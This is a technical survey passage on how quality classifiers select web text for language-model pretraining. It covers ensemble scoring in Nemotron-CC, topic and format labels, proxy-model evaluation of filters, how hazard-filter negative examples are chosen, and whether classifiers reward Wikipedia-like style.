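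*Luxical* (2025) tests whether a classifier that uses little compute can match one that uses a lot. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and has an interest in its tool doing well. The tool counts five-token sequences from a list of about 2 million, and a small neural network turns the counts into an embedding. The team trained that network to reproduce the similarities that a larger encoder finds between documents. They then used each of three scorers to select 60 billion tokens from the same 600 billion tokens of FineWeb, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

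| Scorer | Throughput (MiB per second) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's student, on a graphics chip | 1.6 | 36.4% |
| DCLM's fastText | 19.0 | 36.4% |
| Luxical with a small classifier | 23.1 | 36.4% |

Average accuracy across five benchmarks was also similar for all three, and substantially lower for unfiltered text. The light classifiers did about as well as the encoder at 12 to 14 times the speed. But the test can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the architecture, because the scorers differ in both. It also complicates the claim about examples, because FineWeb-Edu's student and DCLM's filter learned from very different examples, with no visible difference in results.

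Li and colleagues had found that after training on 280 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM's finished corpus scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. But the two corpora started from different raw text, and the Luxical result suggests that some of the gap came from that difference or from other steps in building them. The safest conclusion is that poor examples can ruin a filter, but two reasonable sets of examples may work about equally well.

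Developers have since tended to keep fastText but widen the set of good examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) runs DCLM's classifier alongside a second one, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) adds textbooks, highly rated web pages and other sources to OpenHermes and ELI5. It also takes its negative examples from several sources, to make the classifier more robust.

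### Random negatives and hazardous text

Random web pages are convenient negative examples for a quality filter because the filter is meant to pick out pages that are better than a typical web page. A hazard filter has to distinguish dangerous text from harmless text in the same scientific field, and a random sample of the web contains very little of either.

Suppose a developer trains a hazard classifier on equal numbers of dangerous documents and random pages. The vocabulary of some specialist field appears in 90% of the dangerous documents and in 1 of every 1,000 random pages. For a document with that vocabulary, the formula above gives

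0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001) = 99.9%

so a classifier that had learned nothing except the vocabulary would be almost certain that every paper in the field was dangerous. The equal split inflates the probability, but all these papers would still rank above ordinary pages. Held-out data from the same two sources would not expose the mistake. The classifier would find 90% of the dangerous documents with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and both figures would look excellent. Of 200,000 random negatives, only about 200 would come from the field at all, too few to do much to correct it.

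Mislabeled negatives are less of a problem in hazard filtering than in quality filtering. If a tenth of web pages are good, about 20,000 of DCLM's 200,000 negatives were mislabeled. A random sample of the same size would contain about 20 hazardous pages if one page in 10,000 is hazardous.

The remedy is to include harmless documents that resemble the dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues compared several filtering methods, including a fastText classifier trained on text labeled harmful or harmless. They tested the methods on answers written by a model. Answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU served as the harmless documents, and answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, served as the harmful ones. This is a much harder test than telling weapons text from random pages. It may still be easier than real use, because an answer to an exam question is quite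 different from a harmless research paper in a neighboring specialty.

In the filtering pipeline of *Deep Ignorance*, almost all the documents that reach the classifier are such near misses. The pipeline first checks every document against a list of about 6,000 terms, and only the documents with at least two of the terms, about 10% of the total, go on to the classifier. If a developer used random pages as the classifier's negative examples, about 90% of them would be of a kind it never has to classify in use.

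Better negative examples also make the task harder for fastText. When both classes use the same technical terms, those terms do little to distinguish them, and the classifier has to rely on word pairs and word frequency. A safety guide and instructions for the same procedure may differ mainly in how their sentences fit together, which averaging word vectors mostly discards. The two best scorers in the test by Chen and colleagues were language models, and the team filtered its corpus with the smaller one, although fastText would have needed orders of magnitude less compute.

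## Why did Nemotron-CC combine several classifiers?

Models trained on pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers are of similar quality, but the two classifiers mostly select different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran both classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 and counted the pages that at least one rated as high quality.

| Rated high quality by | Pages | Share |
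|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's student only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DCLM's fastText only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

The overlap could have been at most 71%, even if DCLM's classifier had chosen every page that FineWeb-Edu's student chose, because DCLM's classifier chose more pages. In a larger sample, the two selected about 8% and 11% of the text. Two filters picking at random at those rates would overlap on about 5% of their combined selection, so the classifiers' overlap was only about twice what chance would produce.

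The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers tended to select pages from different websites. Su and colleagues listed the top 1,000 sites for each classifier by number of pages selected, and only 368 sites were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favored dictionaries, encyclopedias and sites such as NASA's. DCLM's selected almost four times as many pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and many more from personal blogs and fan fiction. This fits its training, which used answers to questions and instructions as examples of good text.

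*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) later scored 462,494 pages with twelve classifiers and also found DCLM's to be unusual. DCLM's scores were only weakly related to most of the others, and had a rank correlation of −0.46 with those of a newer Nvidia quality classifier. Language may explain much of this. About half the websites in the study were not in English, and DCLM's English-trained classifier scored non-English sites far higher than English ones, while Nvidia's scored them lower.

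Su and colleagues at Nvidia wanted more good text because developers were training for longer. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than either the DCLM or the FineWeb-Edu filter had kept, and much of what they kept was duplicated. Nvidia estimated that about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens were unique, and only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion. If two filters select different good pages, combining them keeps more text without accepting pages that both reject.

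### How the ensemble scores a page

Nemotron-CC uses an ensemble of three classifiers, meaning that it combines their scores into one decision. Two are built like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, with the same encoder and the same 460,000 sample pages, but one learned from scores given by Mixtral 8x22B and the other from scores given by Nvidia's Nemotron-340B. The third is DCLM's fastText classifier. Su and colleagues left out FineWeb-Edu's original classifier for licensing reasons, because it had learned from a Llama model's scores.

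The raw scores are on different scales, so the team replaced them with ranks:

1. Each classifier scores every page.
2. For each classifier, the team sorts the pages by score and divides them into 20 buckets of about 5% each, numbered from 0 to 19. Bucket 19 holds the highest scores.
3. A page's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers.
4. The 20 final scores are grouped into five quality levels.

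Suppose a forum post explains how to adjust the gears on a bicycle. The Mixtral student ranks it above 55% of pages, which puts it in bucket 11. The Nemotron student ranks it above 62%, for bucket 12. DCLM's classifier, which learned from answers of this kind, ranks it above 97%, for bucket 19. The final score is

max(11, 12, 19) = 19

and the post goes into the high level. If the team had averaged the three numbers, the post would have scored 14 and gone into the medium level. A developer using either student alone would probably have discarded it.

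Su and colleagues set the levels by further training a partly trained model on text from each bucket and comparing the benchmark results. The table shows the resulting levels. For comparison, two calculated columns show the share of pages each level would hold if the three classifiers always agreed and if their scores were unrelated.

| Level | Final scores | Share of tokens | If they always agreed | If they were unrelated |
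|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% | 5% | 12.8% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% | 30% | 51.3% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% | 25% | 17.3% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% | 35% | 4.3% |

The actual shares are much closer to the last column. The comparison is rough because Nvidia counted tokens and the calculation counts pages. But it suggests that the three classifiers disagree about a great many pages, even though two of them were trained on the same sample and use the same encoder.

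The evidence supports some boundaries between the levels better than others. Text from bucket 19 gave much better results than text from any other bucket, which is a good reason to treat it separately. Results differed only marginally among buckets 12 to 18, so there is little basis for placing bucket 18 above the medium level.

Taking the maximum also lets one classifier promote a page on its own, and low scores from the other two can't correct a mistake. In a quality filter, this lets in some mediocre pages. A hazard filter built this way would miss fewer dangerous documents, but it would flag every harmless document that any of its classifiers wrongly flagged. Su and colleagues had the resources to try only one way of combining the scores, so they don't know whether an average would have worked better.

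Nvidia combined classifiers to get a wider selection of documents. A classifier trained on a different definition of quality helps with this because it gives high scores to some documents that the others score low. Penedo and colleagues had found no benefit in combining the scores of three teacher models for FineWeb-Edu, but those models all scored documents by the same criterion, and the aim was to make the scores more accurate.

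### Did the larger selection work as well?

Su and colleagues compared the ensemble with single classifiers by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Web text from 13 snapshots made up 73% of the training data, and the rest was the same for every model. They averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks and left MMLU out of the average.

| Classifier | Share of text rated high quality | Average | MMLU |
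|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's student | 8% | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| DCLM's fastText | 11% | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Mixtral student | 9% | 58.1 | 53.2 |
| Nemotron student | 14% | 58.0 | 54.9 |
| Ensemble | 25% | 59.4 | 56.4 |

The ensemble selected 25% of the text, compared with 9% to 14% for its three members, and had a higher average benchmark score (59.4 against 58.0 to 58.4). Its lead over DCLM's classifier depends on Social IQA, a three-option test about everyday social situations. The models for DCLM's classifier and the Nemotron student scored about 34% on it, which is close to guessing, while the other three, including the ensemble's, scored about 46%. Without Social IQA, DCLM's average is 61.5 and the ensemble's is 61.1.

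The selections also differed in size, which affects the comparison. After extraction and filtering, the 13 snapshots held about 1 trillion tokens, so the 8% selected by FineWeb-Edu's student classifier would be about 80 billion tokens, and the 25% selected by the ensemble about 250 billion. Each model was trained on 730 billion tokens of web text. If all of that came from the selected pages, training went through the student's selection about nine times and the ensemble's about three times. The ensemble was built to provide more text, and some of its advantage may come from that larger supply of distinct text.

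Su and colleagues describe the improvement as higher recall of high-quality text, but nobody can calculate recall without identifying all the good pages in a snapshot, which nobody has done. The ensemble uses the highest of three classifiers' ranks, so at a given cut-off it always selects at least as much text as each classifier alone. The larger share by itself is therefore not evidence of an improvement. The useful result is that a model trained on more than twice as much text did about as well.

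Nvidia built the finished corpus from 99 snapshots, keeping 4.4 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text, including text from the lower quality levels. It added 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model wrote by rephrasing pages. A model trained on the whole corpus scored 53.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for one trained on the DCLM corpus, which has about a quarter as much unique text.

### Good pages lost to hand-written rules

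The ensemble can only score pages that earlier filters have kept. Su and colleagues measured how much high-quality text an older set of filters removed, using FineWeb-Edu's student to judge quality. These filters, a set of heuristics and a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia and books, cut the high-quality text in the 13 snapshots from 127 billion tokens to 104 billion, a loss of 18.1%.

The same filters removed about 24% of the text that the student rated lower. By the student's ratings, they were therefore only slightly more likely to remove poor text than good text. Nvidia decided to apply them only to pages that the classifiers had not rated highly. In a test, this raised the MMLU score from 54.1% with every page filtered to 57.5%, but lowered the average on eight other benchmarks from 60.9 to 60.6.

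A mistake at an early stage has the same effect in a hazard filter. In the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, for example, even a perfect classifier could not find a dangerous document that the list of terms had missed.

### Other combinations and later releases

Hugging Face combined the two kinds of selection more simply for *SmolLM2* (2025), a small language model. Its English web text was 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. Training on FineWeb-Edu had given better results on exam-style tests such as MMLU and ARC, while training on DCLM had given better results on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. Mixing finished corpora lets a developer fix the proportions in advance, which isn't possible when selecting text by its maximum score across classifiers.

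For GneissWeb, IBM ran DCLM's classifier alongside a second one and added classifiers for science, education, technology and medicine. IBM used these subject classifiers to set separate readability limits, since a good medical page may be much harder to read than a good recipe.

Nvidia has extended its own corpus twice and kept the original ensemble. *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* describes the August 2025 version, which added eight snapshots and used a newer model for rephrasing. The December version, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), added three more snapshots. It also added pages that a language model had translated into English from nine other languages, but only those the ensemble placed in the top two levels.

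After training had begun, the team noticed that some everyday conversations and advertisements among the translated pages had received high scores. For the public release, it had a language model check the data again, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark results. One possible explanation for the high scores is that DCLM's classifier, which was trained partly on text written by language models, responded to the style of the machine translation. Because each page received the highest score that any classifier gave it, one classifier's mistake would have been enough to rate a page too highly.

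Nvidia's more recent models still use the five-level scheme. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that web text rated medium or higher, including rephrased versions, made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of training and 38% in the second. Other developers can choose their own proportions, because Nvidia published the corpus divided by level. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports using the high level three times and the medium-high level once, and leaving out the 2 trillion tokens of the medium level.

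### From one score to several labels

Even an ensemble reduces a page to one number, which doesn't show why the page scored well. Some researchers have instead trained student models to describe pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article.

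Wettig and colleagues also used the teacher-student method. They trained classifiers with 140 million parameters on 1 million labels from a small Llama model, then on 80,000 better labels from Llama-3.1-405B. The classifiers read up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as FineWeb-Edu's student. Topic and format turned out to be nearly independent.

The researchers used the labels to control the mixture of pages. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which proportions would work best on MMLU and HellaSwag. They then filled the quota for each topic and format combination with either random pages or the pages a quality filter ranked highest. The table gives the average score of 1-billion-parameter models on nine benchmarks.

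| Selection of pages | Original selection | With the predicted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's student | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM's fastText | 55.1 | 56.1 |

Choosing the right topics and formats therefore helped about as much as FineWeb-Edu's filter, and using both helped more. Adding the mixture to FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the HellaSwag score the most, from 56.0 to 62.5, but did not improve the MMLU score. Since the researchers had tuned the mixture for both tests, the average score may overstate its benefit on other tests.

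Wettig and colleagues also measured how much each quality filter depends on topic and format. They copied the proportions of topics and formats that a filter produced, but ignored its scores for individual pages. This preserved up to 84% of the improvement for FineWeb-Edu but worked considerably worse for DCLM. DCLM's classifier must therefore make finer distinctions among pages of the same kind, while FineWeb-Edu's student largely favors certain kinds of page. This difference helps explain the small overlap between the two.

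Labels can also show how a filter changes a corpus, which an average benchmark score would not. Negoiță and colleagues adopted WebOrganizer's categories for Romanian and found that their educational filter increased the share of pages about food, whereas the English filter had reduced it.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, extends the idea to 24 trillion tokens and twelve categories of labels covering topic, format, complexity and quality. A student model with 0.5 billion parameters assigned the labels, and its agreement with other annotators was within 3% of that achieved by Qwen2.5-32B, a model 64 times its size. Developers can use the labels to assemble a specialized dataset with a database query. Datasets built this way performed 8.0% worse than the best existing web datasets in mathematics, but 14.3% better in code, 24.5% better in science and engineering, and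 8.6% better in medicine.

Labels of this kind may suit hazard filtering better than a single score. Whether a document is dangerous depends on several things, including its subject, its technical depth and whether it gives instructions. A news report and a laboratory procedure can share a subject, and a quality score might rank either higher. With separate labels, a developer could remove the procedure and keep the report. If the policy changed, the developer could rewrite the query without scoring the corpus again. The developer could also use the labels to see which harmless fields were losing the most text.

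The existing categories are too broad to identify hazardous text. WebOrganizer puts all of science, mathematics and technology under one or two topics, and its designers deliberately merged rare subjects into larger groups, but a hazard filter needs to separate rare subjects from the rest. Requiring several labels also makes the filter miss more hazardous documents. If a rule requires three labels, each correct for 90% of hazardous documents, and their errors are independent, the rule will find only 73% of those documents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

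A developer could reduce the misses by using a loose rule to select candidates and a stronger model to judge them. Nvidia did something similar for a different purpose when it built *Nemotron 3 Nano*. It used Essential-Web's labels to find about 14 million advanced, technically correct science documents, then had a 235-billion-parameter model write questions based on 9 million of them. For a set of that size, a large model could read every candidate and make the final decision, instead of leaving it to a small student model.

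## How do researchers test whether a quality filter works?

A quality filter is meant to produce a better language model, so a student model's agreement with its teacher doesn't show that the filter works. Su and colleagues point out that a classifier's labels may not match how useful the text is in training. Li and colleagues found that even human judgments of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data.

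Li and colleagues also tried PageRank, which scores a website by the links that point to it, as a measure of quality. They sorted web pages into five equal groups by this score and trained a model on each. The five models had CORE scores (DCLM's average over 22 benchmarks) between 26.1 and 27.3, while a model trained on a random sample of all the pages scored 27.8.

Researchers therefore judge a filter by the model that its text produces. Training a full-size model for every candidate would cost too much, so they use a proxy model, a small or partly trained language model that stands in for it. The usual test has four steps:

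1. The researchers make one version of the corpus with each filter.
2. They draw the same number of tokens at random from each version.
3. They train one model on each sample, with the same architecture, number of parameters and training settings.
4. They give every model the same benchmarks and compare the scores.

Since only the data differs, any gap in the scores comes from the filter or from chance.

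The same kind of test can expose mistakes elsewhere in a pipeline. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of FineWeb together, expecting better results, but their test models hardly improved. To find out why, they trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that deduplication had kept and another on text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text had more advertisements and badly formatted pages, so the team switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

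### Three test designs

Penedo and colleagues tested filters by training many small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters. Each model in these tests trained on about 28 billion tokens, roughly the amount earlier research had found most efficient for that size. The team trained two models on every version of the corpus, with different random samples of the text and different starting weights, and compared the average scores. It used longer runs of 350 billion tokens to confirm that the gains from successive filters added up. Training more than 70 models in all took about 80,000 H100 hours. That is 13 times the compute used to score the whole corpus with FineWeb-Edu's student, although the total also covers tests of text extraction and deduplication.

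Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments across five scales. Models train on about 20 tokens per parameter at the four scales that use the least compute, and on about 40 at the fifth.

| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 |

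All entrants to the DCLM benchmark use the same training code and settings at a given scale, so a team can compare a new filter with earlier ones without repeating the earlier training runs. The team can also test each idea with 26 hours of training, reject the weak ones, and reserve larger runs for the few that look promising.

Su and colleagues at Nvidia compared 20 buckets of pages using a model with 8 billion parameters. They took one model that had completed 70% of its training, about 900 billion tokens, and continued training it separately for each bucket over another 50 billion tokens. In each continuation, 34% of the tokens came from the bucket under test and 66% from the model's usual mixture, so that the data did not change too abruptly. The 20 continuations totaled 1 trillion tokens, so together they took about as much compute as one complete run of that length, which was about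 41,000 H100 hours.

A model this large and this far into training scores well above chance on difficult benchmarks, which small models often can't do. But only about 17 billion tokens come from the bucket, compared with the 900 billion the model has already trained on, so the test can miss modest differences. This may partly explain why buckets 12 to 18 gave nearly the same results. The test also measures what a bucket adds late in training, and its text might be more or less useful at the beginning.

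### Choosing the benchmarks

To get a clear signal from small models, Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between runs on different samples of the same corpus, rose steadily during training, and were above chance. They used eight, including HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, and cut the large ones to 1,000 questions so that they could test the models repeatedly during training. Li and colleagues picked the 22 CORE tasks for much the same reason. Above-chance scores are harder to get when testing hazard filters, because a small model may know almost nothing about a dangerous subject even without filtering.

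A filter chosen this way can do poorly on whatever the benchmarks leave out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on their corpus are weaker at code and mathematics than at language understanding, which they attribute to their focus on language.

Even on a single benchmark, the scoring method can change the result. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, or to the full answers. Li and colleagues scored the same models both ways on MMLU. With letters, every model of about 1 billion parameters scored around 25%, the same as guessing, while some scored above chance with full answers. But differences between larger models were harder to see with full answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM's corpus beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu by almost 10 points with letters, while the two were about equal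 with full answers. Hugging Face had used the full-answer method to test FineWeb-Edu, so some of the apparent disagreement between the two projects comes from the scoring method.

Averages can also conceal a large effect. Li and colleagues varied the minimum length of passage that their deduplication tool checked for repeats. Models trained on 276 billion tokens scored 44.5 on CORE and 32.5% on MMLU with a minimum of 5 tokens, and 45.3 and 44.3% with a minimum of 13. The CORE scores were nearly the same, but the MMLU scores differed by almost 12 points. The team had also divided the two corpora differently for processing, which may account for some of the difference. With half as much training, the MMLU gap was only 2.4 points, and a developer who stopped there might have dismissed it.

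### How often does a small model pick the better corpus?

This approach assumes that the best filter for a small model is also the best for a large one. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on ten methods of building a corpus. They compared results from models of three smaller sizes with results from models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlations were 0.838 for models of about 400 million parameters, 0.956 for 1 billion and 0.982 for 3 billion.

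These figures are encouraging, but they come from only ten methods. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.44 to 0.96. The correlation used, Pearson's *r*, also measures how closely the results follow a straight line across all ten methods, so it can be high even if the small models rank two similar filters in the wrong order. Developers often have to choose between similar filters.

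In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues measured those choices directly. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. This took about 820,000 H100 hours. The corpora included C4, FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM corpus, and versions filtered with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier at different thresholds. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio in most of DCLM's tests, because developers now tend to train small models for longer.

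The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers defined the correct choice as the corpus whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score across ten benchmarks and the three runs. They then counted how often the scores of smaller models favored the same corpus. Random guessing would be right half the time. Scores from models with 150 million parameters favored the correct corpus about 80% of the time, and each of these models needed about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model.

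Whether 80% accuracy is good enough depends on how many decisions developers make this way. Most of the wrong choices are probably between corpora of similar quality, where an error does little harm. But developers usually settle the steps of a pipeline one after another, and if errors were independent, they would get five decisions in a row right only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>).

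Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Predictions for ARC Easy, the simpler half of ARC, were useful with a hundred-thousandth of the final compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no smaller model picked the better corpus much more often than chance. The only models that did better were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. Social IQA was hard to predict at every size, and Nvidia's ensemble had a higher average score than DCLM's classifier only because of this benchmark. In general, a benchmark is easier to predict if repeated runs on one corpus give similar scores or if different corpora give widely different ones.

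### Measuring probability instead of accuracy

Magnusson and colleagues also found that accuracy is often a poor measure for very small models. Suppose two models trained on different corpora give the correct answer to a question probabilities of 0.10 and 0.24, while both give a wrong answer 0.30. The second model has learned more, but both get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same. The average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, does reflect the difference.

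With this kind of measure, small models trained with only 0.01% of the final compute predicted the better corpus more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks. That is about enough compute to train a model with 10 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. On the programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy had predicted the better corpus only slightly more often than guessing. Two mathematics benchmarks showed no such improvement, and once the test models used about a tenth of the final compute, accuracy tended to be the better predictor.

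An alternative is to train models of several sizes on each corpus and extrapolate. Magnusson and colleagues fitted two curves for this. The first predicts the loss *L*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the benchmark's answers, from the training compute *C*. The second predicts accuracy from the loss:

*L* = *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup> + *E*

accuracy = *a* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*L* − *L*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) + *b*

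The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results of the small models. In principle, the curves can show that a corpus that trails at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones, which a test at one size can't do. But none of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions than a test at a single size with the same compute. The better versions' predictions of final accuracy were off by about 3 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many filters.

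The corpora's curves often crossed, though the researchers found it hard to tell a true crossing from noise. Their results stop at 1 billion parameters and DCLM's correlations stop at 6.9 billion, so neither study shows that a ranking still holds for the much larger models that leading developers train.

### Variation between runs

Two models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds will not get the same scores. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most benchmarks. If each filter gets *n* runs and the standard deviation of a single run is *σ*, the standard deviation of the difference between two filters is

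*σ* × √(2 / *n*)

With *σ* = 2, this is 2.8 points for one run per filter, 2.0 for two runs and 1.6 for three. On a benchmark this noisy, a lead of 1 or 2 points after single runs could easily be due to chance. An average over many benchmarks varies less, which is a good reason to compare filters on averages despite what they can hide.

### Do the training settings favor one filter?

Comparing corpora under fixed training settings can mislead, because settings that suit one corpus may not suit another. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM's corpus and on a version with stricter deduplication. DCLM's corpus produced the better model at one learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a model makes at each training step, but the stricter version produced the better model at a slightly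 higher rate. Since developers normally tune a large model's settings to its data, Wang and colleagues argue that the best corpus is the one that gives the best model after tuning.

They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. The change in loss on a set of test text is roughly

−*η* (*g*<sub>test</sub> · *g*) + ½ *η*<sup>2</sup> (*g*<sup>T</sup>*Hg*)

where *η* is the learning rate, *g* and *g*<sub>test</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the training and test text, and *H* describes how the test loss curves. The first term is large when learning from the corpus also helps with the test text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and can cancel the benefit.

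In a made-up example, the two bracketed quantities are 3 and 40 for corpus A, and 2 and 10 for corpus B. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.028 with A and 0.0195 with B, so A looks better. At 0.1, it falls by 0.10 with A and 0.15 with B, so B looks better.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training proxy models at a much lower learning rate than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 corpora, six of which mixed pages that scored well with pages that scored badly on a perplexity filter like CCNet's. At standard learning rates, the proxy models' ranking of the corpora had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger model tuned separately for each corpus. The correlation was above 0.92 at much lower rates.

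One weakness of this method is that a model trained so slowly learns little, and its loss mainly reflects how closely the corpus resembles the test text. Wang and colleagues used text from The Pile for most comparisons. Rankings on ordinary benchmarks also improved, but a developer who chose unsuitable test text would select the wrong data.

Wang and colleagues also criticize *DataDecide* for using one configuration for all corpora, because its conclusions may hold only for those settings. However, when Li and colleagues had earlier trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three corpora with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps a model's parameters small), DCLM's corpus always came first, RedPajama second and C4 third. These corpora differ far more than Wang's two versions of DCLM do. The results suggest that the ranking of corpora stays the same across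 settings when they differ greatly, but may change when they differ only slightly.

The measured size of a filter's benefit is less stable than the ranking. Li and colleagues tested their fastText filter on 6.9-billion-parameter models with two configurations, and the second also had a lower weight decay.

| Learning rate | CORE, no filter | CORE, filtered | MMLU, no filter | MMLU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
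| 0.0003 | 38.3 | 41.0 | 25.4% | 29.2% |
| 0.001 | 39.7 | 44.1 | 25.5% | 38.3% |

The filter's gain on MMLU more than tripled, from 3.8 points to 12.8, when the settings improved. The benefit of better data therefore depended on the settings, although the paper describes the two as separate improvements that add up. A developer who tested the filter only at the lower learning rate would have found it useful but badly underestimated its benefit.

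### Filters that run out of text

A short test can also make a strict filter look better than it would in a full training run. Suppose one filter keeps 200 billion tokens and a looser one keeps 2 trillion. A proxy model trained on 28 billion tokens would not repeat any text from either set, and the strict filter may well produce the better model. A full training run of 2 trillion tokens would go through the strict filter's set ten times. Su and colleagues cite earlier research which found that repeated text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. The looser filter might then produce the better model, and the ranking can reverse at high compute.

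DCLM's rules deal with part of this problem by setting the pool of raw text at about 57 times the number of training tokens at every scale. Without this limit, a team at the smallest scale could keep less than 0.1% of the largest pool, and its filter might score well but could never supply enough text for a large model. A filter that keeps 1.6% of the pool, as DCLM's finished pipeline did, supplies slightly fewer tokens than the training run uses at each scale. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a model reads the same selection many times.

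A developer could imitate the repetition by shrinking the selections along with the training run. In the example, the proxy model would train ten times on 2.8 billion tokens from the strict filter, or once on 28 billion from the loose one. But a small model may not respond to repeated text as a large one does. Wang and colleagues tested only single passes and leave the design of tests with repeated data as an open problem.

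## Do quality classifiers measure quality or style?

A filter that raises benchmark scores must be selecting useful text, but the improvement doesn't show which features of the text the classifier responds to. A classifier could rate a good encyclopedia article highly because it explains its subject well or because it reads like an encyclopedia article. To separate the two, a researcher can rewrite a page in a different style, keep its content the same, and check whether the classifier's score changes.

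### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's student classifier and the two student classifiers that Nvidia trained for Nemotron-CC.

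| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that rose to 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's student | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral student | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron student | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the figures in the paper's main text. The exact figure for FineWeb-Edu's student is uncertain, because the abstract gives about 7% instead and the results table contains only mean scores.

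In Hugging Face's held-out sample, FineWeb-Edu's student classifier scored only 7.5% of pages at 3 or higher, so an extra 5% to 7% is a large increase. If the whole crawl were in Wikipedia style, the filter might select almost twice as much.

One published example is a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. Restyling raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes the filter. The new version has a heading and calls the writer "the user", but it is no more educational than the original. A blog post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, barely changed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and FineWeb-Edu's student classifier gave the restyled versions a higher average score in every area.

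Some of the increase is legitimate. The FineWeb-Edu prompt gives credit for coherent and clear writing, and rewriting a messy page can make it more coherent. The rewriting also changed some content. For example, it added a closing sentence recommending the binary lesson to educators. The study didn't train any models on the restyled pages, so it can't show that letting them through the filter would do harm. Nvidia deliberately adds rephrased pages to its corpus. But clearer writing hardly explains why a tea review should pass as educational.

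### Do people agree with the scores?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the problem starts with the teacher model by giving FineWeb-Edu's prompt to master's students in language processing. Three of them scored each of 100 pages. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than those of Llama-3.1-70B, which is slightly newer than FineWeb-Edu's teacher model.

This figure probably overstates the gap on ordinary pages. The researchers picked the pages whose classifier scores changed most after restyling, then balanced the sample so that each teacher score was equally common. About half the pages therefore had a teacher score of 3 or more, compared with 9% in Hugging Face's sample. A sample with so many high scores will include more that are high by mistake, so a second rating will tend to be lower.

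A constant gap would also matter little, since a developer could correct for it by moving the threshold. It would matter more if people and the teacher ranked the pages differently, which an average difference doesn't measure.

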